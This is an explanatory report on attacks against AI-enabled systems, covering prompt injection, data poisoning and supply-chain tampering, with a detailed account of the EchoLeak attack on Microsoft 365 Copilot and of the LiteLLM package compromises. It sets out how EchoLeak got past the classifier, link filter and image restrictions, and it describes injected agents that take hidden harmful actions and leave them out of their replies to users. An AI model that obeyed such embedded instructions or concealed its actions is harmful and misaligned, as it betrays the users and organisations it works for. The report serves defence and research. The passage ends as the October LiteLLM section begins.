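# Security risks to AI-enabled systems: attacks that could disrupt operations and how they differ from earlier cyber incidents

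## What it means to depend on AI, and where such systems can be attacked

Organisations now use AI models for parts of their daily work, such as answering customers, writing software and driving taxis. An *AI-enabled system* is any system in which an AI model's output decides or carries out part of the work. Examples include a filter that blocks suspicious card payments and a chatbot that tells people when their parcel will arrive. The security of such systems concerns what an attacker can do to the model or the rest of the system, and how much of the organisation's work stops or goes wrong as a result. Several bodies have forecast a large incident caused by such an attack.

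An *AI agent* is a type of AI-enabled system in which a language model (a model that produces text) chooses which tools to call and acts on the results. A *tool* is a function that the agent can call, such as sending an email, running a command or changing a database. A chatbot without tools can give a customer a wrong answer, but an agent with tools can also transfer the customer's money to somebody else.

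Attacks on AI-enabled systems are often confused with attacks that use AI. *UK regulators warn AI is shrinking the time firms have to patch* (Financial News, 2026) reports a warning issued in November 2026 by the Bank of England, the Prudential Regulation Authority and the Financial Conduct Authority, which supervise British finance. They said AI is shortening the time between the discovery of a software flaw and the first attack that exploits it. That problem affects every firm that runs software, including firms that use no AI. In an attack on an AI-enabled system, the AI is the target, and the attacker may need only an email account. The two kinds of attack overlap when someone uses one AI to break into another.

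### A refund agent, step by step

A hypothetical online kitchenware shop uses an AI agent to handle its customer-service inbox, which is not an unusual arrangement. A customer writes that a kettle, order 48213, arrived cracked, and asks for a £40 refund.

The shop's software first builds a *prompt*, which is all the text a language model receives at once. The prompt contains the developer's instructions, including a rule that damaged goods qualify for a refund of up to £100 within 30 days of delivery. It also contains a description of each tool, the customer's message, and any documents the software has fetched.

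The model can only return text, but some of that text follows a fixed format that names a tool and its inputs, such as a request to look up order 48213. The shop's software recognises the format, runs the lookup, adds the result to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back to the model. The prompt now includes the delivery date and the price, and the model produces a second call, for a £40 refund. The software sends this request to the shop's payment company with a *credential*, meaning a password, key or token that proves a right of access. The payment company checks the credential, finds it valid and moves the money. The order's entry in the shop's database changes from "delivered" to "refunded", and the model writes the customer a note.

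The software issues refunds with the shop's own key when the model requests them, so the payment company cannot tell a refund the shop wanted from one that a stranger manipulated the model into requesting. The prompt also reaches the model as a single run of text. Developers mark which parts are theirs, and training makes models favour those parts. This marking influences the model strongly but does not force it to treat the customer's words only as information and never as instructions.

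*Least privilege*, the practice of giving a person or program only the access its task needs, is therefore important. The shop could ask for a payment key that only allows refunds to the card that paid, up to £100 each and £3,000 a day. The payment company would enforce those limits regardless of what the model writes. Telling the model in its prompt to stay under £100 is a much weaker protection, because an attacker who can manipulate the model can get it to ignore that instruction.

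### Five places to attack it

Security specialists sort harm by what it damages: *availability* (whether a system works when people need it), *integrity* (whether its data and actions are correct) or *confidentiality* (whether its secrets stay secret). The shop loses availability if the refund agent stops working, integrity if the agent refunds the wrong people, and confidentiality if it gives a stranger a customer's home address. An attacker can reach the agent in five places, and the likely harm depends on which one.

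The easiest part for an attacker to reach is the content that the model reads. Anyone who writes to a customer-service address can put text into the prompt, including instructions to refund their last five orders. The instructions can also be in something the agent fetches, such as a product review or an attached invoice, which makes the attack an indirect prompt injection. Neither version requires a break-in or coding skill. The most immediate risk is to integrity, since the attacker's obvious goal is a refund that the shop does not owe. Confidentiality is also at risk if the agent can both look up other people's orders and send email, because the right message may get it to send one customer's details to another. Stopping the agent's work this way is harder, although a message that makes it repeat the same lookups will waste time and money.

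An attacker can also tamper with the data used to train the model, months before the shop switches the agent on. A language model learns from an enormous quantity of text, much of it from the open web, and the shop may have trained it further on old customer conversations. Slipping harmful examples into either collection is called data poisoning. It might make the model approve any refund request that contains a certain odd phrase. This damages integrity, and the shop will struggle to notice, because the agent behaves normally with everybody who does not use the phrase. Poisoning could instead damage availability by making the model answer in gibberish, or leak data by making it repeat parts of the prompt. However, an attacker who plants examples on the open web cannot know who will use the model or which tools it will have.

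Ordinary software around the model builds the prompt, recognises the tool calls and runs them. Developers assemble much of this software from free packages that strangers maintain. An attacker who gets a few lines of code into one of those packages doesn't need to manipulate the model, because the code runs with the same access as the agent's program. The malicious code can copy customer messages, issue refunds or delete the table of orders, so confidentiality, integrity and availability are all at risk.

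Credentials are themselves a target, because a thief with the payment key can order refunds directly from the payment company, even when the agent is not running. This compromises integrity, and also confidentiality if the key gives access to customer records. The shop's response then reduces availability, because it has to cancel the key, and the agent cannot issue refunds until someone has issued a new key and installed it everywhere the old one was used. A thief who steals the key that the shop uses to pay for the model can also stop the agent by using up the shop's allowance.

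The remaining part that can be attacked is the service that runs the model. A shop of this size would rent the model from a provider, which may rent its machines from a cloud company. If an attack or an ordinary fault takes the provider down, the shop's agent and those of the provider's other customers all stop at the same time. An intruder inside the provider might also read prompts or alter answers, breaching confidentiality and integrity, but an outage is the main harm to plan for.

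British financial firms often rely on outside suppliers for AI, especially for their most important systems. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026) reports a survey of 196 firms by the Bank and the FCA. According to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), outside suppliers provided 39% of the AI systems these firms reported, and 53% (up from 35% two years earlier) of those they classed as highly material. The three largest cloud and computing providers accounted for 79% of the cloud and computing relationships in the survey, so an attacker who wanted to disrupt many firms at once would have only a few providers to target.

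An attacker can also use one part of a system to reach another. A line of text in an email might lead an agent to print a credential, which the attacker might then use to open the database.

### Advice, approval and acting alone

The damage an attack can do depends on what the organisation lets the model do without a person. In the most cautious arrangement, the model only advises. It reads a customer's complaint about a kettle and suggests a refund, and a clerk decides whether to grant it and enters it by hand. With more trust, the model prepares the refund and waits for a clerk to approve it. With the most trust, it issues the refund itself, and staff find out afterwards from the accounts.

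If a malicious email reaches a model that only advises, a person sees one strange suggestion and may well reject it. If the agent acts alone, the email triggers a refund within seconds, and a thousand such emails trigger a thousand refunds before anybody looks, up to the payment key's limit. Requiring a clerk's approval gives protection somewhere between the two, depending on the clerk's workload. A clerk with 400 refunds to approve in eight hours has 72 seconds for each, without breaks. In that time they will mostly read the agent's summary of the case, which the attacker's text may have shaped, so their approval protects the shop much less than a reader of its procedures manual would expect.

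In the Bank of England and FCA survey, 80% of the 105 firms that answered the detailed questions had deployed agents, DIGIT reported. Firms could give more than one answer about what the agents did. Decision support was the most common, at 80%, while 46% had agents that carry out actions within preset rules, 22% had agents that need a person's approval for certain actions, and 2%, or about two firms, had agents that start and finish actions with little human involvement.

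The 2% leaves out some systems that act without supervision. The refund agent belongs among the 46% because its limits are fixed, but it still moves money with nobody watching. More reassuringly, no more than 9% of the firms expected to use agents to execute trades, start payments or approve customer outcomes, even counting plans for the coming year.

Other surveys suggest that financial firms give AI agents far more autonomy. CIO Dive cites a June report by the Cloud Security Alliance, a nonprofit, which found that 62% of financial services firms had deployed agents and that 93% of those firms gave the agents autonomy. The gap between 2% and 93% probably has more to do with how the word "autonomy" is used than with what banks do, since any agent that takes a step without asking has some autonomy. The regulators' breakdown is more useful because it shows what the agents are allowed to do.

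### How many organisations use AI

In the latest Business Trends and Outlook Survey, which the US Census Bureau runs every two weeks, 25.0% of American establishments used AI and 28.2% expected to use it within six months (Lichtenberg, *Goldman crunches the layoff math*, 2026). Use has grown during the year. It was between 17% and 20% from December 2025 to May 2026 (U.S. Census Bureau, *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users*, 2026).

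The Census Bureau's figures on business AI use are hard to compare with earlier years because the question has changed. Until November 2025 the Bureau asked whether a business used AI in producing goods or services, and since then it has asked about any business function. *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) charts both series. Among firms with at least 250 employees, around 12% answered yes in September 2025 and around 30% in February 2026, and some of that increase must come from the broader question. By October the share was 40.7%. Later that month the Bureau changed the form again because of an executive order, and it now asks about "Super Intelligence", with a note that this used to be called AI. That change may also have affected the December figure.

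A count of firms also gives a two-person bakery the same weight as a national bank. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) uses a longer set of questions that the Bureau put to businesses between November 2025 and February 2026. About 117,000 replied, a response rate of around 10%. The survey found that 18% of firms used AI in some business function, but the share rises to 32% when firms are weighted by number of employees. Among very large firms in information, professional services and finance, it was 50% to 60%.

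The Office for National Statistics (ONS) found in June 2026 that 35% of British businesses with ten or more employees used AI, up from about 12% in late 2023. Surveys of executives report much higher figures. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia and found that 69% of their firms used AI. The ONS says such gaps arise partly because some surveys measure direct use by workers or particular business functions, while others ask whether the firm uses any AI technology at all.

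These numbers count organisations that use AI, but evidence on how extensively they use it suggests that far fewer depend on it. Only 10% of the British businesses using AI told the ONS that they used it extensively. In the American data, 57% of the firms using AI had it in three or fewer business functions, most often sales and marketing. The executives Yotzov and colleagues surveyed used AI for an average of an hour and a half a week.

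Agents are harder still to count, since the headline questions in the American and British surveys do not distinguish an agent that issues refunds from a program that drafts advertisements. In a survey of 3,500 businesses commissioned by Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology in early 2025, agents were the least used type of AI among adopters, according to Technopolis, one of the firms that ran it. They have spread since, mostly in big companies. *The state of AI in 2026*, a survey by the consultancy McKinsey (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026), found that 40% of respondents from organisations with revenues above $1 billion said they were scaling up agents, up from 27% a year before. Among smaller organisations the share stayed at 22%. A consultancy's survey is likely to be less representative of business as a whole than an official one, but the tilt towards large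 firms matches the Census figures.

### Working by hand

The harm an outage does depends on how much work nobody can do until the system is restored, so the fallback matters as much as the attack. Suppose the kitchenware shop receives 2,000 messages a day and a clerk can answer 50. The shop once employed 40 clerks but, with the agent, now employs five. If an attack stops the agent for two days, 4,000 messages arrive, the five clerks answer 500, and 3,500 customers wait. If the shop had kept 20 more trained clerks in other jobs and could call them back, the same attack would leave only 1,500 customers waiting.

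The fallback also affects how quickly an organisation is willing to react. If the shop suspects that somebody is steering its agent, the surest remedy is to switch the agent off. A shop with clerks ready to take over can do so on suspicion alone, but a shop without them would cause its own outage, so it will be tempted to wait for proof while the bad refunds continue.

A fallback needs trustworthy records as well as people. After an attack on integrity, the clerks cannot sort out refunds from a database that the agent has been corrupting for a week. They need a clean copy from before the corruption began and a log of what the agent did afterwards. They also need to remember how to do the job. *An eye on AI in financial services*, the law firm Burges Salmon's account of a global survey, lists "collective forgetting", in which people lose the ability to step in by hand, among the key risks.

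For now, most organisations using AI still have people to fall back on if it fails. According to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, 66% of the American firms using AI used it solely to assist with tasks, and only 2% of firms had cut jobs because of it. The ONS found that 63% of British businesses using AI to improve their operations reported no change in headcount, and 6% reported a reduction. In the American data, however, job cuts were more common where firms had spread AI across more functions and invested more in running it. If that pattern holds, the firms that depend most on AI will tend to have the fewest people to fall back on.

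This suggests four questions about any incident. Did an attacker get in through one of the five places, or was no attacker involved? What was the AI system authorized to do, given its credentials and any approval it had to wait for? What happened, and was anyone actually harmed, or did researchers only show that the harm was possible? What limited the damage, or would have limited it?

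## Instructions hidden in an email: the attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot

In January 2025 researchers at Aim Labs, part of the security company Aim Security, found a way to steal an organisation's internal information by sending one of its employees an email, which the employee did not have to open. The email contained instructions that Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant in Outlook, Teams and other Microsoft programs, would follow when the employee later asked it a question. Aim called the flaw EchoLeak and reported it privately to Microsoft, which fixed it in May. Both companies made it public on 11 June 2025. Nobody has documented any harm to a customer, and Microsoft said no attacker had exploited the flaw, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*.

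EchoLeak is an indirect prompt injection, like the instructions hidden in an invoice that the refund agent fetches. Only an organisation's own staff can use its Copilot, but anyone can email them.

### How the email got the data out

When an employee asks Copilot a question, it searches their mailbox, files, internal websites and Teams chats for relevant passages and adds them to the prompt. The attacker therefore had to get an email into the prompt and then get information out of the answer. Microsoft had safeguards against both steps. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) describes how Aim's researchers got past them.

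Microsoft used a classifier, a model trained to recognise prompt injections, to block them before they reached Copilot. The researchers wrote their instructions as if to the employee, without mentioning AI, and the classifier let the email through. Business emails often ask people to find or send something, so a classifier strict enough to block this one would probably block a lot of legitimate email too.

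The email also had to look relevant to whatever the employee asked. Such search systems commonly cut documents into chunks and represent each chunk as a point in a mathematical space, where passages with similar meanings lie close together. They then represent the question as a point too and retrieve the nearest chunks. A short email occupies one point, so it comes up for very few questions. The researchers didn't know exactly how Copilot's search worked, so they wrote a long email with sections on onboarding, leave and other staff matters, and repeated the instructions in each section. Copilot then retrieved the email for questions on a variety of topics.

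Once in the prompt, the instructions directed the model to add the most sensitive information available to it to the end of a web address on the attacker's server. A web server records the addresses that visitors request, so opening that address would deliver the information to the attacker. Copilot removed outside links from its answers to prevent this, but its filter missed a less common link format that puts the address on a separate line, like a footnote.

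At that point the attack still needed the employee to click. The researchers removed the click by having Copilot include an image, because a browser fetches images automatically. Microsoft allowed the browser to load images only from certain sites, which did not include the attacker's server but did include Microsoft Teams. One Teams service would fetch any address passed to it, so the browser contacted Teams, which then contacted the attacker's server and delivered the information.

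The email also included an instruction never to mention it, so Copilot did not list it as a source. According to *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), the employee would have seen nothing more suspicious than a broken image.

Security researchers call this a "zero-click" attack, although the employee did have to ask Copilot a question, as they would in normal use. The attack could expose anything in the prompt, including the earlier conversation and any files Copilot had fetched. It could not expose the company's whole archive at once, because the attacker received only what was in the prompt for a particular question.

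Copilot had little authority in this case. It could read whatever the employee could read, and it could write an answer, but it could not send an email. The leak happened because other software treated part of its answer as a web address to visit.

Ravia writes that, to Aim's knowledge, no setting or user behaviour would have prevented the attack. Customers were protected because the people who found the flaw reported it and Microsoft could fix it on its own servers, without customers having to install anything. Reddy and Gujral describe EchoLeak as the first known case of prompt injection "weaponized" to take data from a working product, but its only known use is the researchers' demonstration.

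Several of the weaknesses were ordinary software faults, such as the gap in the link filter and the way the Teams service handled requests. Fixing any of them would have stopped this particular attack. The model's tendency to follow instructions in an email is harder to fix. In June 2026, Microsoft published *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), a notice of another Copilot flaw that could let an outsider inject commands and obtain information.

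### SQL injection and its cure

Many security specialists compare prompt injection with SQL injection, an attack on databases that is nearly 30 years old. In December 2025, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, in which David C, the centre's technical director for platforms research, argues against the comparison.

SQL is a language that programs use to query databases. Suppose the kitchenware shop's website has a box where customers type an order number, and a careless programmer has simply joined whatever they type to the end of a command. A customer types 48213, and the database receives:

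`SELECT * FROM orders WHERE number = 48213`

It returns that order. A stranger then types `48213 OR 1=1`, and the database receives:

`SELECT * FROM orders WHERE number = 48213 OR 1=1`

The database returns every order because one always equals one. It has treated the stranger's input as part of the command rather than as data.

A *parameterised query* prevents this. The program sends the command with a gap in it, `SELECT * FROM orders WHERE number = ?`, and sends the customer's text separately. The database works out the structure of the command before it considers the text, so no wording can change the command, only fill the gap. If the stranger tries again, the database looks for an order whose number is literally "48213 OR 1=1" and finds none, or reports an error.

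### Why a language model has no such gap

A language model processes the whole prompt as one sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It calculates how likely each possible token is to come next, picks one, adds it to the end and repeats. The developer's rules and the stranger's email go through the same calculation, and both affect the result. David C argues that the model has no equivalent of the question mark in the database command, because it has no category of text that can only be data.

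The marks that developers put around their own text, or around an email, are also tokens, so an attacker can imitate them or write text that counteracts them. David C describes such marking, and the training that reinforces it, as attempts to impose a distinction on a technology that does not make it. He thinks there is "a good chance" that nobody will ever fully fix prompt injection the way programmers fixed SQL injection. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, similarly writes that this is not a problem one solves and moves on from.

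He suggests treating the model as a *confused deputy* instead, the established name for a program tricked into using its privileges for someone who lacks them. In EchoLeak, Copilot had the right to read the company's files and the sender of the email did not, so the sender got Copilot to read them for him. Programmers can usually fix a confused deputy by making it check whose request it is carrying out. But a language model cannot reliably identify whose words it is acting on, so David C calls it an "inherently confusable deputy".

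This argument concerns whether protection can be guaranteed and doesn't establish how often attacks succeed. A model could in principle resist nearly every injection without any guarantee that it would resist the next one. That might be good enough for a tool that drafts advertisements, but it is a weaker defence when an attacker can make thousands of attempts and needs only one to work. The centre also fears a wave of breaches if developers overlook the difference.

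### From leaking to disruption

An agent with more tools than Copilot had could do more damage if attacked in the same way. David C advises developers to assume that an attacker who controls the content will be able to use every tool the model can call. If the shop lets its email agent edit the orders database, a message could lead it to delete the orders waiting for dispatch, and the warehouse would have nothing to send. An agent that pays suppliers could send the next payment to a different account. An agent that manages the shop's website could set the price of every kettle to a penny. It could also change the address to which the site forwards complaints, which might delay staff in learning about the wrong prices.

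Disruption is easier than theft in one respect, because the attacker does not need to get information out. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) argues that an attacker can steal data when an agent has access to private information, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside. Most of the ingenuity in EchoLeak went into that third condition. Blocking outside links and images would not stop an attacker who only wants to delete the orders. The attack only requires an agent that reads the message and has a tool that can change something.

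Such an attack can also be hard to notice. In one test scenario from a competition described below, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. Text hidden in a marketing message makes the assistant mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. The user misses the deadline, even though no system crashes and no data leaves the company. In another scenario, a programmer asks a coding agent to fix a bug and the agent adds a security hole to the software.

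### How often the attacks work

Researchers usually report an *attack success rate*, the share of test attempts that achieve the attacker's goal. One of the largest tests, reported in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026), was a public competition with $40,000 in prizes, supported by AI companies and the British government's AI Security Institute. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models in scenarios that involved using office tools, programming and controlling a computer screen. To succeed, an attack generally had to make the agent take a specified harmful action and leave no sign of it in the reply to the user.

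All 13 models failed at least some of the time. Attacks succeeded least often against Claude Opus 4.5, in 0.5% of attempts, and most often against Gemini 2.5 Pro, in 8.5%. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, an attacker would need 139 attempts to have a better than even chance of breaking Opus 4.5 and 8 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. But the chance depended heavily on the task. Participants found at least one working attack against Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios counted in the results, and against Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37.

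Attacks that beat Opus 4.5, the strongest model, also tended to work on the others. The researchers tried 44 of these attacks on the other models, where they succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time. One template, which presents the situation as a simulation with a fake control panel, worked with small changes in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. An attacker can therefore develop a message against one model and send it to organisations that use another.

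Attackers in the competition could see the conversation so far and knew exactly which action they had to trigger, advantages that a stranger writing to a company would lack. Dziemian and colleagues therefore regard their rates as an upper bound for attacks that get a single turn with the agent. However, the rates include every rough draft. Counting only the roughly 68,000 attempts that participants formally submitted for judging raises the overall success rate from 3.2% to 12.8%.

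In an earlier competition, nearly 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports success rates of 27.1% for indirect injections and 5.7% for instructions typed straight to the agent. These rates evidently use a narrower count than all attempts, because the roughly 62,000 successes are only 3.4% of the 1.8 million. The difference between 27.1% and 8.5% therefore doesn't show that models improved threefold. The gap between indirect and direct attacks is more informative because both rates come from the same competition. It suggests that models were much worse at resisting instructions in documents than instructions from a user. When the researchers replayed a selected set of strong attacks, the attacks almost always succeeded against most models within ten tries.

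Attack success rates depend as much on the choice of scenarios as on the choice of models. Dingeto and Leeney (2026), of StackOne Technologies, used a language model to generate attacks in 215 scenarios involving business services such as Gmail and Salesforce. They chose subtle cases, where it was unclear whether the user had authorised the harmful step. Without added defences, the attacks' success rate ranged from 32% to 81% across eight models.

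The available figures for the newest models come mainly from PromptArmor, a company that sells AI security services. Its *FrontierBreach* test inserts attacks into long professional tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio. The attacks succeeded 2.4% of the time against Gemini 4 Carbon, 7.6% against GPT-6 Astra, 10.0% against Claude Fable 5.2 and 91.4% against Grok 4.5. Across the 21 models first tested, the rate was 34.9%. PromptArmor has a commercial interest in alarming numbers, and it designed the test around attacks that still work on leading models, so the differences between models tested in the same way are more useful than the absolute rates. Newer versions were not always safer. The rate for Grok fell to 33.3% with version 4.7, but the rate for Kimi rose from 31.4% with K3 to 50.0% with K3.1 Pro.

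Repeated attempts also make attacks more likely to succeed. *The Prompt Injection Problem*, by manveerc, cites Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.6 with all its safeguards on. When the model was controlling a computer, attacks succeeded 8% of the time on the first try and 50% of the time when attackers could keep trying. In programming tasks the rate was zero. To know its own risk, an organisation would have to test its own agent, with its own tools, against an attacker who can keep trying.

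Training on more known attacks does not necessarily lower these numbers. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reports a study in which agents trained on more injection attacks became easier to hijack. A large collection of attacks may consist mostly of the same one repeated, so its size is a poor guide to what the model will resist.

### What criminals are doing

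In July 2026 the security company Proofpoint reported in *Notes from Underground* that sellers on closed criminal forums were advertising tools for these attacks, with subscriptions from about $150 a month. The tools generate emails, PDF files, calendar invitations and web pages containing hidden instructions, often in white text on a white background. Calendar invitations may be the hardest to defend against, because some calendars add them before anyone accepts, and an assistant summarising the week's meetings would then read them. One PDF passed the antivirus programs on the checking service VirusTotal because it contained no malicious code, only a sentence asking for spreadsheets. Proofpoint was unsure whether an agent would read the part of the file that held the sentence.

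Other researchers have found hidden instructions on live websites. The security company Forcepoint identified ten in April 2026, including attempts to delete files, trigger a $5,000 PayPal transfer and obtain a secret key, according to Particle.news' *Researchers Confirm 10 Live Indirect Prompt Injections Targeting AI Agents*. In July, Mascellino (2026) reported in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* that the security company Zscaler had found sites trying to push agents into making cryptocurrency payments. These findings show what the attackers wanted, but not that any agent complied.

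A broader search found fewer serious attempts. Google's researchers looked for known injection patterns in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and found pranks, attempts to improve search rankings and some malicious attacks, SecurityWeek reported. Google noted that many of the first matches were false alarms from articles about prompt injection. According to Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web*, the researchers saw little use of the more advanced data-theft methods published in 2025 and concluded that attackers had not yet applied that research at scale. The search did not cover social media, and it could not find instructions in private email, the route EchoLeak used.

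Proofpoint's July research had not established that criminals were using these attacks widely, according to *Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026). The company attributes the slow start to criminals still making good money by deceiving people, which gives them little reason to switch methods. It expects that to change as organisations adopt more AI applications worth attacking.

### Limits outside the model

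If the model will sometimes follow the wrong instructions, the system around it has to restrict what it can do as a result. David C recommends safeguards in ordinary software, like the limits on the shop's payment key. He highlights a rule from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes content from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's level.

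In the kitchenware shop, the software would check who sent a message before passing it to the model. While the message was in the prompt, the agent could do only what the sender could do on the shop's website, such as look up their own orders or request a refund. Hidden instructions to delete the orders table would fail because customers cannot delete it. The software has to identify the sender correctly, which a forged email address could prevent. It must also keep the restriction in place as long as the message, or the model's summary of it, remains in the prompt.

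The rule would have stopped EchoLeak if it had been applied to Copilot. The sender was an outsider with no right to see internal files, so Copilot could not have used the email and the files in the same answer. But the rule would also have blocked a lot of legitimate work, such as checking whether a supplier's new quote matches the signed contract, which requires Copilot to read an outsider's email and an internal file together. Microsoft's patches reportedly included options to keep outside messages away from Copilot in some situations, and Reddy and Gujral acknowledge that this "reduces functionality".

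A more elaborate design is meant to keep some of that usefulness. David C points to CaMeL, a system by Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich that splits the job between two models. One receives only the user's request and writes a plan, which ordinary software carries out. The other reads the untrusted content but has no tools, and can only return information for use in the plan. An instruction in the supplier's email cannot add a step such as deleting a file, because the plan already exists when the second model reads the email. The separation resembles the one in a parameterised query, although it lies between the models, not inside either of them.

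Even with this design, the email could still make the second model report the wrong price, and the plan would then proceed with a false figure. The design also suits tasks whose steps are known in advance. If an employee asks an agent to "deal with whatever the supplier needs", the email has to determine the steps, which the design is meant to prevent.

Researchers have started to measure how much such defences reduce agents' ability to complete tasks. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested a version for groups of agents and recorded no successful attacks on one benchmark, according to EconoTimes' *Multi-CaMeL Records 0% Attack Success in AI Agent Benchmark*. On another, the agents' task completion rate was 3.2 percentage points lower than that of agents with individual safeguards. The drop could be larger when compared with agents that have no defence. Dziemian and colleagues also warn that attackers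 who adapted their methods have beaten earlier defences with reported attack success rates of zero.

Underhill recommends simpler, cheaper measures, such as restricting the destinations an agent can contact and requiring approval for sensitive actions. David C also suggests logging tool calls, including failed ones, because an attacker will probably need several attempts and the failures may give an early warning. Approval only helps if a person actually gives it. Constantin (2026) reported in *AI agent security* that in July 2026 the security company Manifold Security showed that a separate browser extension could fake a user's click to start built-in tasks in Anthropic's Claude for Chrome, including reading the user's Gmail.

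If the remaining risk is still too high, David C advises that the job may not suit a language model. Many organisations will only have to choose what the model is allowed to do. The kitchenware shop can let a model read its email without letting it delete orders, and a clerk can do the occasional deletion by hand.

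## Tampered AI software: the LiteLLM and Amazon Q releases

The safeguards just described run in ordinary software around the model, so an attacker who tampers with that software can remove them. In a *supply-chain attack*, the attacker reaches victims through software or a service they trust. The NotPetya malware, for example, reached victims in 2017 through an update to an accounting program. The kitchenware shop's refund agent uses free packages, which often depend on other packages. If the shop installs the newest version of each package whenever it rebuilds the agent, a tampered package can be running on its servers the same day.

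Two such attacks hit LiteLLM, a library many organisations use to send requests to AI models, in March and October 2026. An attacker had already tampered with Amazon's coding assistant, Q, in July 2025. That attack was more unusual because the harmful part was a plain-language instruction for the assistant to carry out.

### Why LiteLLM is a valuable target

LiteLLM gives programs a single way to reach models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others. An organisation can build it into a program or run it as a gateway, a server that forwards all the organisation's requests to AI models. The gateway needs a credential for every AI service it uses, so it holds the most valuable keys in an organisation's AI systems, as Cornelißen points out in *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer* (2026). A thief with these keys can run models at the organisation's expense or, as with the shop's key, use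 up its allowance. The same machine often holds passwords for databases and cloud accounts, which would let the thief delete records as well.

If the gateway stops, everything that depends on it stops too. LiteLLM (2026) reported that between 7 and 9 September 2026, a bug in its software repeatedly made one customer's gateways run out of memory, and thousands of requests failed. An attacker in control of a gateway could cause the same outage on purpose, though the people who attacked LiteLLM in 2026 seem to have been more interested in credentials.

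### The March attack

The March attack reached LiteLLM through Trivy, a security program that scans software for known flaws. Datadog Security Labs' *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) traces the campaign back to 19 March, when attackers compromised Trivy. LiteLLM ran Trivy in its build pipeline, the automated system that tests and packages each new version, and the pipeline installed the tampered copy automatically. The attackers, a group called TeamPCP, reportedly took credentials from the pipeline and used them to publish their own versions of LiteLLM (Akamai, 2026).

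They uploaded version 1.82.7 at 10:39 UTC on 24 March and version 1.82.8 thirteen minutes later. Both went directly to the Python Package Index (PyPI), the public site from which programmers install Python software. LiteLLM's public source code on the code-hosting site GitHub contained nothing malicious, so reading it before installing the package would not have revealed the tampering.

Both versions searched the victim's machine for cloud credentials, database passwords, administrators' server login keys, and the settings where programs often keep their AI keys. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), they encrypted what they found and sent it to the attackers, in one case at an address resembling LiteLLM's own.

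The malicious code in version 1.82.7 ran only if a program loaded the gateway part of LiteLLM. Version 1.82.8 also included a file that Python runs every time it starts, so installing the package was enough to trigger it. The file launched another copy of Python, which ran the file again, and so on until the copies overwhelmed the machine. This runaway copying was a mistake by the attackers and made the attack visible.

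The company FutureSearch was the first to report the attack to PyPI. The attackers apparently tried to suppress the warning. According to FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026), hundreds of automated accounts flooded a public GitHub discussion of the problem, and LiteLLM's owner account closed the discussion. FutureSearch concluded that the attackers had very likely taken over that account too.

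### Downloads, installations and victims

*aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026), a paper on controlling what agents may do, reports about 47,000 downloads in three hours, which seems to combine two separate accounts. FutureSearch's *LiteLLM Hack* counted 46,996 downloads in the first 46 minutes, and FutureSearch believed PyPI had blocked both versions by then. The three-hour period matches an alert from NHS Digital (2026), which put the block at 13:38 UTC. LiteLLM has said the packages were available for about 40 minutes.

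According to PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026), the tampered LiteLLM releases were available for 2 hours and 32 minutes and were downloaded more than 119,000 times. These are probably the best figures, since PyPI runs the site and blocked the releases. They also fit together better than the alternatives. Reaching 119,000 downloads in 40 minutes would take almost 3,000 a minute, while PyPI puts the normal rate for all versions of LiteLLM at about 1,700.

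The number of victims is much harder to establish. Build pipelines often start from a blank machine and download everything again on each run, so one company can account for hundreds of downloads. A download also doesn't always lead to an installation, and some installations never ran the malicious code. FutureSearch found that 14,532 of the downloads it counted were of version 1.82.7, which was harmless to anyone who didn't use the gateway part. It treats each of the 23,142 downloads of 1.82.8 made with pip, Python's standard installer, as a separate environment in which the malware ran. Many of those environments may have belonged to the same organisation or contained nothing worth stealing.

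In August the security company CloudSEK (2026) announced that the attack had potentially affected more than 2,500 organisations and 434,000 build pipelines. The headline of SC Media's *LiteLLM supply chain attack impacted over 2,500 organizations* (2026) omits "potentially", but the article says that CloudSEK reconstructed who was exposed and that the figures need independent verification. The pipeline figure is more than three times PyPI's download count, so most of those pipelines cannot have downloaded a tampered version from PyPI. Exposure gives an organisation reason to check its systems but does not show that it lost anything.

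The harm to software makers is better documented. LiteLLM lost control of its releases and published no new version until 30 March. On 27 March the attackers published two tampered versions of a package from the communications company Telnyx. PyPI attributes this tampering to the same compromise of Trivy. Akamai reported that a ransomware group had announced a partnership with TeamPCP, which increased the danger to anyone whose credentials TeamPCP already held. Australian police have since charged two alleged members of TeamPCP.

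### The October attack

After March, LiteLLM rebuilt its release process with more checks. On 21 October 2026, that process produced a malicious version, 1.107.0. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026) describes how it happened.

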